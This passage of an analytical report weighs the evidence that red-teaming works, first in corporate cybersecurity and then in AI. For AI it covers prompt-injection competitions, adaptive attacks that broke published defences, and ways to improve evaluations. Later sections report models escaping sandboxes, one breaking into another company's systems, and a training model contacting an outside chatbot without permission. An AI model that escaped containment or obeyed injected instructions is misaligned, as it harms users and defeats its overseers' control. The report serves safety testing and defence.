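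The 2023 study has no figure for exercises of any kind because Marsh McLennan left out measures that it expected to reduce the cost of incidents more than their number. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), which includes such measures, reports that organisations that regularly held tabletop exercises and breach-response drills were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. At the incident rate in the earlier study, that would be roughly one fewer incident a year for every 100 organisations.

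The 13 per cent figure is probably the closest thing to a published figure for red-teaming, but it does not measure red-teaming alone. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the organisations with better results held "tabletop exercises and red-team tests", without giving separate figures for the two. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) mentions tabletop exercises and contracts with incident-response companies, but not red teams. The figure may therefore mostly reflect tabletop exercises, and quoting it as the effect of a red-team exercise would be misleading.

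It may not be the effect of tabletop exercises either. Marsh attributes it to the "secondary benefits" of planning for incidents, such as better security habits and stronger controls. This is plausible, but companies that already have good habits and strong controls are also more likely to hold exercises. Marsh also has a commercial interest, since it sells insurance and risk advice and has long encouraged its clients to plan for incidents. Woods and Seymour worry about this kind of bias in industry research, but find it reassuring that the measures with the best results, such as installing updates quickly, are hard to sell. Red-team exercises are easier to sell, so a favourable result for them wouldn't be reassuring in the same way.

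### How the comparison misleads in both directions

Tested firms can easily have a 13 per cent lower breach rate than untested ones even if the exercises have no effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, half are well funded and have a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, while half are poorly funded and have a 15 per cent chance. If 54 per cent of the well-funded firms and 40 per cent of the others run exercises, 9.3 per cent of the tested firms would suffer a breach, compared with 10.7 per cent of the untested ones. The rate is lower only because a larger share of the tested firms are well funded.

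Real data show signs of this problem. In one study that Woods and Seymour discuss, 69 per cent of ransomware victims that used multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those that did not. Multifactor authentication doesn't help victims recover encrypted files, so the organisations that used it were probably better prepared in other ways.

Differences in detection can make a useful exercise look harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 untested firms suffer a breach and half of them notice, so 50 report one. In another 1,000 firms, exercises prevent 20 of the 100 breaches that would otherwise occur and teach defenders to notice 80 per cent of the rest, so 64 firms report one. The tested firms have 20 per cent fewer breaches but report 28 per cent more. Insurance claims are less affected by this bias when an attack is obvious, such as when criminals encrypt a company's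 files, but a company can't claim for a theft it never discovers.

Tested firms may be more attractive targets. Banks have more to steal than most companies, and regulators make many of them run exercises. Comparing breach rates at banks with those at untested furniture shops could make red-teaming appear to cause breaches.

### Companies that start testing after an attack

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) helps to show how much the timing of a purchase matters, because its researchers try to interview the same organisations every year. In the summer of 2025 they interviewed 521 businesses, nearly all with at least 50 employees, and 273 charities with incomes above £1 million a year. In the previous year, 82 per cent of the businesses and 77 per cent of the charities had had an incident. These figures are a poor guide to which organisations were well defended,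 because they include phishing emails, which one business said it received by the hundred every day.

The survey's comparison of first and second interviews is more useful. It leaves out phishing, covers 1,247 organisations from all five years, and separates incidents that caused harm or disruption from those that did not. Of the organisations that reported a harmful incident at the first interview, 57 per cent reported one at the second, compared with 30 per cent of those that had first reported only harmless incidents and 16 per cent of those that had reported none. Organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were also more likely to improve their basic security controls afterwards.

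Red-team exercises that had no effect could appear to increase harm if organisations were more likely to buy them after a harmful incident, because those organisations are also more likely to have another. If 40 per cent of the organisations with a harmful incident started red-teaming, and 20 per cent of the others did, then at these rates 43 per cent of the tested organisations would report a harmful incident at the second interview, compared with 35 per cent of the untested ones.

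Comparing the same organisations before and after the exercise would give the opposite impression. All the organisations that started testing after a harmful incident had one in the first period, by definition, but only 57 per cent would have one in the second. A red-team company could truthfully advertise a 43 per cent fall in the number of these customers with harmful incidents without having helped any of them. Companies that buy an exercise after an unusually bad year can expect the next year to be better even if the exercise has no effect.

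The survey's headline findings include no estimate of whether red-team exercises reduce incidents. Its analysis over time mostly examines whether incidents are followed by changes in security. Researchers could instead test whether changes in security are followed by fewer incidents, but the UK government acknowledges two problems with the data. Organisations can report only the incidents they have detected, and 44 per cent of those that agreed after the third year to continue did not take part in the fourth. If many of them dropped out because they were recovering from an attack, the remaining sample would understate how many organisations had incidents.

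### Academic attempts to correct for these problems

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, reviewed the research on cyber losses and security measures. They found that simple comparisons can produce the absurd result that organisations which spend more on security or install more updates are compromised more often. In studies that accounted for how exposed organisations were and how much attackers threatened them, security did help explain which ones were compromised. But the review concluded that an answer to which measures reduce harm was "unavailable based on current evidence".

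Woods and Seymour later collected 128 results from 18 studies, 11 from industry and the rest academic. Organisations did best when they left few systems open to attack and installed security updates quickly. None of the studies was a randomised trial, and none of the results covers red-team exercises or penetration tests. The closest result comes from an IBM study of 26 factors, in which planning and testing incident response was associated with the third-largest reduction in the cost of a breach. IBM sells security services, and its "testing" doesn't necessarily involve a red team.

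The lack of results on red-teaming doesn't mean that it fails. As Woods and Seymour point out, researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. Outsiders can scan the internet for a company's outdated servers, but they can't see whether it hired a red team. The review also gives red-team exercises some indirect support, because red teams often recommend closing unnecessary routes into a network and installing missing updates. That support applies only if the organisation makes the repairs, and many Pentagon organisations did not.

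*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) is the best attempt to deal with the timing problem. It uses a compulsory government survey of Israeli firms, which covered 20 security precautions and whether each firm had handled a cyberattack in the past year. The sample was the 993 firms that knew about a government security directive issued in 2017. In a simple comparison that allowed for size and industry, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident.

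Gandal and colleagues suspected that many firms had added precautions after being attacked, so they used an "instrumental variable", a factor that affects how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with whether it suffers an incident. Their factor was whether the firm had fully carried out the 2017 directive. Firms that had done so probably adopted their precautions earlier, before the period in which the survey counted incidents. This method reversed the result, with each extra precaution reducing the chance of an incident by 4.7 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic precautions, such as strong passwords and prompt updates, reduced the chance from 80 to 42 per cent.

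That effect is large but very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the six precautions runs from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. The method also depends on the directive being connected with incidents only through those precautions, which is doubtful. Gandal and colleagues regard carrying out the directive as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may protect themselves in ways that weren't on the survey's list. An "incident" could also be a failed attack that security staff had to deal with. The study doesn't estimate the effect of any single precaution, so it provides no evidence about red-teaming in particular. It is mainly useful here as a warning that data from the same 993 firms can make security look harmful or helpful, depending on how researchers handle timing.

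Studies of American hospitals have also produced conflicting results. Gandal and colleagues cite one in which hospitals that invested more in security were more likely to have had a breach. Another separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and in that study hospitals that had invested early were less likely to have a breach later.

### What security professionals believe

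Vendors often cite polls of security staff as evidence that exercises work. Exabeam, which sells software for detecting attacks, ran a typical one at the Black Hat security conference in 2019. Help Net Security's *Most IT pros find red team exercises more effective than blue team* reports that 35 per cent of respondents said their defenders never or rarely caught the red team, 62 per cent said they caught it occasionally or often, and 2 per cent said they always did.

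These are opinions and are hard to turn into a detection rate. "Occasionally" and "often" could mean one exercise in ten or nine in ten, and people who attend a hacking conference do not represent companies in general. The respondents may also have meant different things by a red-team exercise. Almost a quarter said their organisations ran one every month, which is hardly possible for exercises as long as those of European banks, so many were probably thinking of something much smaller.

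In the same poll, 74 per cent said their companies had spent more on security infrastructure because of red-team and blue-team tests. Exabeam benefits from such spending, but the claim is believable, since an embarrassing report can help justify a bigger budget. If the bigger budget then prevents a breach, the exercise deserves some of the credit. A study that compared only firms with equal budgets after the exercise would miss that part of the benefit, so it should match firms on their budgets before the exercise instead.

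### What insurers and regulators could do with their data

Insurers could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), a report for an insurance-industry research body, says that insurers hold rich data on incidents and losses but still struggle to tell which clients are riskier. They would therefore gain from knowing whether red-teaming reduces claims. They could start by asking clients when each exercise took place, who carried it out, and whether a retest confirmed the repairs. Marsh already matches questionnaires to claims, so it could follow clients that start testing and compare them with untested clients of the same size and industry that had the same claims history beforehand.

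A lottery would provide more convincing evidence. An insurer could offer to pay part of the cost of an exercise, choose the winners at random from the clients that apply, and compare their later claims with those of the other applicants. About 900 applicants would be enough to detect a halving of incidents. To detect a smaller effect, several insurers would have to combine their results. Brokers could help with this because they already see claims from many insurers. The trial should also record the size of each loss, because an intrusion that a company ends within 20 minutes still counts as an incident but costs much less than one it notices after five months.

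Regulators first need consistent records of the harm that cyber incidents cause. In 2024 the White House office that coordinates US cyber policy said that measures of results "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general", according to *Counting the costs*, published by the Atlantic Council think tank. The think tank recommends adding consistent, regularly updated figures on harm to the incident reports that US rules require, and making one federal body responsible for publishing the results. To learn whether red-teaming reduces that harm, the body would also need to know which organisations had been tested, and when. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, already has this information for its own exercises, and a 2022 law provides for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to it.

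European supervisors, who hold unpublished results from their tests of banks, could also compare firms just above and just below the size thresholds that largely determine which firms must take a test. These firms should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their later losses would be better evidence than a comparison of volunteers with everyone else. Few firms are likely to be close to any one threshold, so supervisors would have to combine several years of data from many countries.

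## Human red-teaming of AI models

AI developers have borrowed the term "red-teaming" from security, and many people expect the practice to make AI safer. It means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave in harmful or forbidden ways so that its developer can learn from the attempts. A tester might try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, or trick an AI agent into sending a customer's records to a stranger. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) rightly criticizes this definition as vague, because it doesn't say who should attack, which harms they should look for or what should happen to their findings.

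*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term from military war games through computer security to AI. AI red-teaming lacks most of what distinguishes a red-team exercise from other security tests. CISA's red team attacked live networks in secret, so it could find out that nobody was reading the alerts. An AI red-teamer usually types messages to a model on a test platform, with the developer's knowledge and no blue team to evade. This shows whether the attempts succeed, but not whether the developer would notice a real customer making them, or how soon it would close the account. Most AI red-teaming is closer to a penetration test, or to a bug bounty when anyone can join.

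### Six early exercises

Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises with public accounts. Microsoft tested Bing Chat, OpenAI tested GPT-4, DeepMind tested Gopher, and Anthropic tested two versions of Claude. The sixth was a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. The exercises had little in common. Some used experts in fields such as national security, some used members of the public, and DeepMind used language models as the attackers. Two of the developers described six or seven months of testing before release, while paid members of the public had 30 to 50 minutes for each task. With so little time, they tended to return to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested.

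In all six cases, the red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None of the exercises led the developer to withhold the model. Releasing the models would be reasonable if the developers had first fixed the problems, but they gave so few details of their repairs that Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether they had. Only three of the six accounts included examples of the harmful behaviour, although Anthropic published a full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave the complete cost of the exercise. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may have done more in private than they disclosed.

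Many tests now involve AI agents, which can send emails or change files, so a successful attack can do more than produce offensive text. Outside testers also now have a larger role. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first publicly downloadable model, lists a public bug bounty, external red-teaming and several other independent tests before release. Some researchers now publish the cost of testing. In one test of a defence, described in *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven expert red-teamers worked a total of 144 hours for about $20,000, or roughly $140 an hour.

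### How instructions affect what people find

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier pieces of work, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions and conditions differed in 13 ways, including how long the instructions were, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they gave examples. One exercise simply asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. The time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Two exercises meant to test the same model for the same harm may therefore differ greatly.

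To measure the effect of the instructions, the researchers ran simulations using the same AI attacker and method throughout. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For each of the resulting 45 sets, the AI attacker wrote 100 attacks, then refined them and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results, which another AI model judged.

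| Instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples of harm / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Risk named broadly / more narrowly / precisely | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

A gap of seven percentage points between two developers' models may have nothing to do with safety if only one developer's red-teamers receive examples. The kind of harm tested also affected the success rate. The researchers estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent, respectively.

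Attacks were sometimes less successful when the instructions were more precise. On the largest of the five models, they succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3 per cent when they named a specific danger. The researchers think explicit requests triggered refusals. A red team with a precise brief might therefore miss a way around the safeguards that it would have found with a vaguer one, and report that the model is safe. However, some of the successes with the vague brief may have involved less serious harm.

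The simulations had no human participants, and people may depend less on the exact wording of instructions than an AI attacker does. The evidence on examples and definitions is also weaker than the table suggests. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so something else in those sets could explain the differences. About 500 attacks came from each of the 45 sets, and any oddity in one set's wording would affect all of its attacks. The statistical tests don't account for this, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The properties in the table explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in results. Still, the main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a stronger commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

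### When the organisation doesn't want to know

Good instructions do little good if managers ignore the findings. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean an expensive redesign and a missed deadline.

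One red team attacked an AI weather-forecasting product and fabricated disaster reports. Its managers first thought the fake reports might be useful for promotion on social media. But the team had also broken into the systems behind the product, through a flaw the defenders couldn't repair, and the managers angrily ordered it to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the red-teamer said. At another company, a manager hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Managers at a British bank may also want the blue team to win, but they would have to answer to a regulator who can demand every draft of the report.

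Some of the testing was mainly for show. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand forbidden terms and tried to make the system produce them. Such a test can find only the harms on the list. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-worst in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would probably go after only the worst.

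The red-teamers often had little standing to object. In one project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. In another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. Working closely with the developers also had a drawback, because red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for flaws where the developers expected them.

These are the red-teamers' own accounts, and some of the findings they say managers ignored may have been unimportant or badly explained. The researchers recruited the 17 participants through social networks and personal referrals, and five were university researchers, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are, even in China. But the problems are unlikely to be limited to China or to AI, because the Pentagon's auditors also found that reports didn't reach people who could act on them and that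 repairs competed with other work for money.

### Who decides what counts as harm

AI red-teamers often have to argue that a model's answer is harmful, whereas a security red team that takes over a network's central system has clearly succeeded. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse the prompt collections with which researchers test models. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews mainly describe academic practice.

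Ten of the 22 people reused existing datasets and generally accepted the datasets' definitions of harm. One of them removed about 100 prompts on copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Another found that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. The other 12 people made their own datasets, which gave them more freedom but still required them to choose which harms to include. For example, one kept only the social stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the US.

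Nineteen of the 22 studied only single messages, although a model that refuses a direct request may give in later in the conversation. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. This is a serious gap because, as one of them pointed out, it takes a professional to judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. If a model invents instructions that would never work, one researcher may count the attack as a success because the model didn't refuse, while another may count it as a failure because the answer is useless.

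How researchers define a successful attack can change which model looks safer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on AI red-teaming and compares eight ways of judging harm on the same model outputs. The success rate depended on the method and on where the researchers set the threshold, and in one comparison the ranking of the two models did too. With only two models and one set of prompts, the comparison can't show how often rankings change. Still, readers can't interpret a success rate without knowing the criterion for success.

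The definition of an "attack" varies too. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) gave twenty people 45 minutes each to attack a model. It counted 52 of their 82 attempts as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate was 63 per cent, or 80 per cent counting the ambiguous cases as successes. Each attempt was a whole conversation, with almost seven exchanges on average. A test that counts every message as an attempt will produce a much lower rate, so a model with a rate of 5 per cent in another study isn't necessarily far safer.

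### Thousands of attackers in public competitions

The largest human efforts have been open competitions. In the spring of 2025, almost 2,000 people spent a month attacking AI agents based on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. Zou and colleagues' *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which made an agent break its rules. The agents worked with simulated tools in 44 invented situations. An AI judge assessed each claimed success, and experts from the UK government's AI Security Institute could hear appeals.

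Contestants made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had specified. They succeeded in 12.7 per cent of sessions, each of which could include several attempts. The rate was 5.7 per cent for direct attacks, in which the contestant chats with the agent, and 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks, in which the contestant hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The overall success rate per attempt was only about 3.4 per cent.

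Zou and colleagues then replayed a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. When they tried one attack per forbidden behaviour, the attacks worked for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. When they tried ten, the attacks worked for nearly all the behaviours on most models. These were the contestants' best attacks, so an ordinary user would succeed far less often, but a criminal could collect good attacks in the same way.

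*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition limited to indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The competition therefore partly tested whether attacks would be detected, although an AI judge stood in for the user and no security staff were watching.

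The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, which makes the comparison fairer. All of these models have since had successors, so the figures are weak evidence of how safe the newest ones are.

Even at a rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But the chance depended heavily on the situation. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 situations, so an attacker who could choose the situation would succeed more often than the average rate. However, the contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real attacker would usually have to find this out or guess it.

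Successful attacks kept increasing roughly in proportion to attempts until the competition ended, so the contestants weren't running out of attacks that worked. As in the experiments on computer networks, the results also depended heavily on who attacked, and a few skilled people had a large influence. The researchers identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and situations. In four of those groups, a single person had contributed all the attacks, and it was a different person each time. Without those four people, the competition might have missed most of its more general findings.

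Findings about AI models are often useful beyond the organisation that was tested, unlike a password file on one bank's shared drive, which doesn't help anyone attack another bank. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. The organisers gave developers the attacks on their own models, and gave the complete set to government institutes in Britain and the US.

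### Published defences against determined people

The competitions mostly tested models as their developers supplied them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences that researchers and companies had designed to stop such attacks. Most of the designers had reported that attacks succeeded close to zero per cent of the time, usually after trying a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated method. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, which showed that the original tests had greatly overstated the defences' security.

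The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, about what the seven experts' 144 hours cost. They could compare people with an automated search on 29 combinations of a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded on 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

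The contest also shows why success rates are a poor way to compare defences. For five of the defences, contestants attacked several models both with and without the defence. In 17 of the 30 published comparisons, they succeeded more often against the defended model. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because contestants had already practised on the undefended one, rather than because the defences helped them. One defence lowered the success rate for five of six models, but contestants still got past it 69 times.

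Automated attackers have improved since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that substantially outperformed people on situations from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. Its developers say this doesn't make it better than human red-teamers in general. But individual human attackers had beaten the automated search only narrowly in 2025, so humans may no longer have the advantage.

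### Did the fixes hold?

All of these attacks, by people or by machines, are good evidence that AI red-teaming finds weaknesses. The studies provide much less evidence on other kinds of effectiveness. None measures whether a developer's staff became better at noticing misuse, or whether users suffered less harm after a model was red-teamed. The competitions counted successful attacks, and the interviews explain why a finding may not be acted on, but neither gives a remediation rate like the one the Pentagon's auditors published.

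Tests of published defences come closest to checking whether repairs work. Some of these defences train a model on known attacks to resist them, which is roughly the AI equivalent of installing a security update. The designers of one such defence tested it against a standard set of old attacks and reported that only 2 per cent still worked. When Nasr and colleagues wrote new attacks for it, 96 per cent worked. The defence would have passed a retest that used the old attacks, just as Harrow's defenders could pass a retest by learning to recognise one program.

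Newer models resist old attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded across all the models in their competition. These worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *GPT-Red* reports that its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier versions of GPT-5. This is progress against those attacks, but it may be because developers fixed particular weaknesses or because they built better models overall. Contestants also had no chance to adapt their attacks to Gemini 3 Pro.

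A replay is also harder to interpret than a security retest, because a model can respond differently to the same message each time. Some attacks that succeeded in the competition failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single replay has a 50 per cent chance of failing even if the developer has changed nothing, but five replays would all fail only about 3 per cent of the time.

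## What the security evidence implies for the design of AI evaluations

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked what AI developers could learn from the history of red-team exercises. They wanted to know whether such exercises can find most of the serious vulnerabilities in an AI system, or whether the system has too many points of attack. They also asked who should run the exercises, what would make organisations act on the lessons, and how organisations could share those lessons without helping criminals.

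The security evidence gives partial answers. One team will probably miss a lot, since ten professionals seem to have found less than half of the weaknesses on one university network. Many lessons go unused when nobody is responsible for the repairs, as happened at the Pentagon. The Bank of England shares lessons fairly safely by publishing the kinds of weakness that red teams find without naming banks or servers. Brundage and colleagues also asked what "patching" means for an AI system, which this evidence doesn't answer.

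### Should AI red-teaming be part of cybersecurity?

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI evaluations should test the software around a model as well as the model itself, because attackers will exploit a weakness in either. Even if a company trained its chatbot to refuse every improper request, an attacker who stole an administrator's password could still read customers' conversations.

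The AI and cyber red-teaming communities have mostly worked separately so far. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers covered planning with the host organisation, scanning for weaknesses or a conventional break-in. Published papers may exaggerate the gap, because academics seldom have permission to attack a company's whole system. Outside academia, for example, a US government team found two new security flaws in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users. The team's attack worked about half the time, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025).

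Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow three things from security. The first is an explicit account of who the attacker is, what they want and what resources they have. For instance, a researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions should check whether a web search would have produced them more easily. The second is written rules of engagement, which protect honest testers from legal action and commit them to reporting flaws responsibly. The third is a shared set of well-maintained tools. A related study from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute also found weaknesses in how AI red teams assess the impact of their findings, according to OODA Loop's *Charting the Evolution of AI Red-Teaming Through a Cybersecurity Lens*.

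Opponents of this view think AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software. Some want separate reporting centres and bug bounties for AI flaws, and fear that the habits of cybersecurity would hold back a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers will take the easiest route regardless of these differences, and that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

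The reply is convincing for theft and sabotage, but less so for harm that involves no attacker. If a chatbot encourages a distressed user to stop eating, there is no intruder to imitate, and a psychologist would be more useful than a hacker. Sinha and colleagues accept the need for such experts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also calls for tests of whole systems, but it treats red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking that should cover an AI system's entire development and its effects on users. A security team would need to hire people from several other fields to run such a programme.

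### Six changes to AI evaluations

The security evidence supports six changes to how developers test AI models. Some would be easier to make when testing a model than when testing a bank.

#### Report how hard the attackers tried

A failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure if the red team had little time. In one of the Pentagon's weapon tests, the team had only 41 hours. A report should therefore state how much time and access the attackers had. This applies almost unchanged to AI evaluations, and a developer can easily record every message a tester sends.

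OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch. These figures describe the testers' variety but not their effort, and a hundred people who each spend a month with a model will probably find much more than a hundred who each spend an hour. Developers should also report the number of attempts, the budget, and whether testers could switch off safeguards or read the model's reasoning.

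Time matters even more when the attacker is an AI model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that took an hour to find a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to limit what it could reach. Earlier models had given up. A half-hour test of the same sandbox would probably have missed the flaw.

#### Use several teams that work independently

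Results depended heavily on who attacked, both on the university network and in the public AI competitions, so the choice of attackers seems to matter when testing models too. Developers have an advantage over banks because they can give every team an identical copy of the model, so one team's attacks don't alert the defenders to the next team.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will evaluate its models' alignment (whether they act as their developer intends), safeguards and monitoring. Four groups should find more problems than one would. But if each examines something different, their results can't be used for a capture-recapture estimate of the problems they all missed. Such an estimate requires at least two teams to attack the same model with the same goal, without sharing notes.

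The teams would also need a rule for when two attacks count as the same weakness. For AI flaws that nobody can fully repair, Sinha and colleagues suggest cataloguing general classes of flaw separately from particular examples, as cybersecurity does. This would at least make the counting consistent.

#### Test whether anyone responds

CISA's two targets in 2026 differed mainly in how their defenders responded, which most AI red-teaming doesn't test.

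An incident described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) suggests that such tests would miss delays in deciding to stop a model. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training without internet access sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after about two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI now has a useful control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but most of the delay in September came between the start of the investigation and the decision to stop.

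Unannounced exercises would measure this delay without waiting for another incident. Testers could pose as customers trying to misuse a model, or make an agent behave suspiciously inside a sandbox, without telling the staff on duty. These exercises wouldn't work for a model that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer can't see what they do with it.

#### Assume that the first safeguard fails

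The water utility learned how easily an intruder could take over its network only because its trusted agents let the red team back in. AI testers can do something similar by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, then checking whether monitoring software or limits on what the AI agent may do prevent the harm.

OpenAI takes this approach with its sandboxes by having groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet, instead of trusting them not to try. It has good reason to, because in July 2026 its models escaped from an isolated test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

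Testing safeguards separately can make their combined protection look much stronger than it is. Suppose a model complies with 1 per cent of attacks, and a monitor misses 5 per cent of the harmful answers in a standard test. If the failures are independent, 0.05 per cent of attacks get past both. But the same disguise may get a request past both the model and the monitor, and in the worst case the full 1 per cent get through. Testers should therefore test the monitor on attacks that have already succeeded against the model.

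#### Give each finding an owner and a retest

The Pentagon's auditors found weaknesses that stayed open because people assumed somebody else had fixed them. AI companies could easily have the same problem. At Microsoft, the AI red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). This division of labour is sensible because product teams know their own software, but it works only if a named person has to deal with each finding by a set date.

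Clear responsibility for fixing flaws may help explain why OpenAI fixed the two in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while the federal agency that CISA tested took more than two weeks to update a server. Responsibility is harder to assign when other companies have built a model into their products, because the developer can retrain the model but only those companies can restrict what it may do on their systems.

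After OpenAI's research model misbehaved while staff were using it, OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added safeguards. It then retested the model by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was minor, but it gives no numbers. It also judged its own repairs, and the Pentagon's auditors would not have accepted that as proof.

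#### Publish failures as well as passes

A developer that runs ten tests and describes only the best two creates the same problem as CISA's selective publication, because readers cannot calculate a success rate. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they know the results. Developers could announce each major test in advance and later publish the number of attempts, successes and repairs.

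Publishing the attacks themselves is riskier for AI than in security, since one attack may work on many companies' models. But keeping them entirely secret can leave other developers' models vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let people extract a model's training data. OpenAI fixed it after researchers reported it, yet Google later released models with the same flaw. Warning other developers privately, then publishing after a delay, would balance these risks better than complete secrecy.

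OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group resolves disagreements. This gives staff a way to raise embarrassing failures, although the company still makes the final decision.

### Where AI models differ from networks

A model's answers vary, and OpenAI warns that its replays might not lead the model to the same misbehaviour every time. A retest should therefore repeat each attack and report how often it succeeds. If an attack that used to work half the time fails ten times in a row after a repair, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent takes 59 failures in a row. Repeating an attack takes little time and computing in short conversations, but much more with agents that work for days.

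Repairs are also less predictable in AI models than in software. A programmer can often close a security hole by changing a few lines of code, whereas changing a model's behaviour may mean retraining it, which can alter its behaviour elsewhere. Some flaws have no known fix. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop small changes to images from fooling image-recognition systems, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress. Repairs outside the model can cause problems too. OpenAI deliberately made its new monitoring cautious, then had to adjust it because it interrupted legitimate work.

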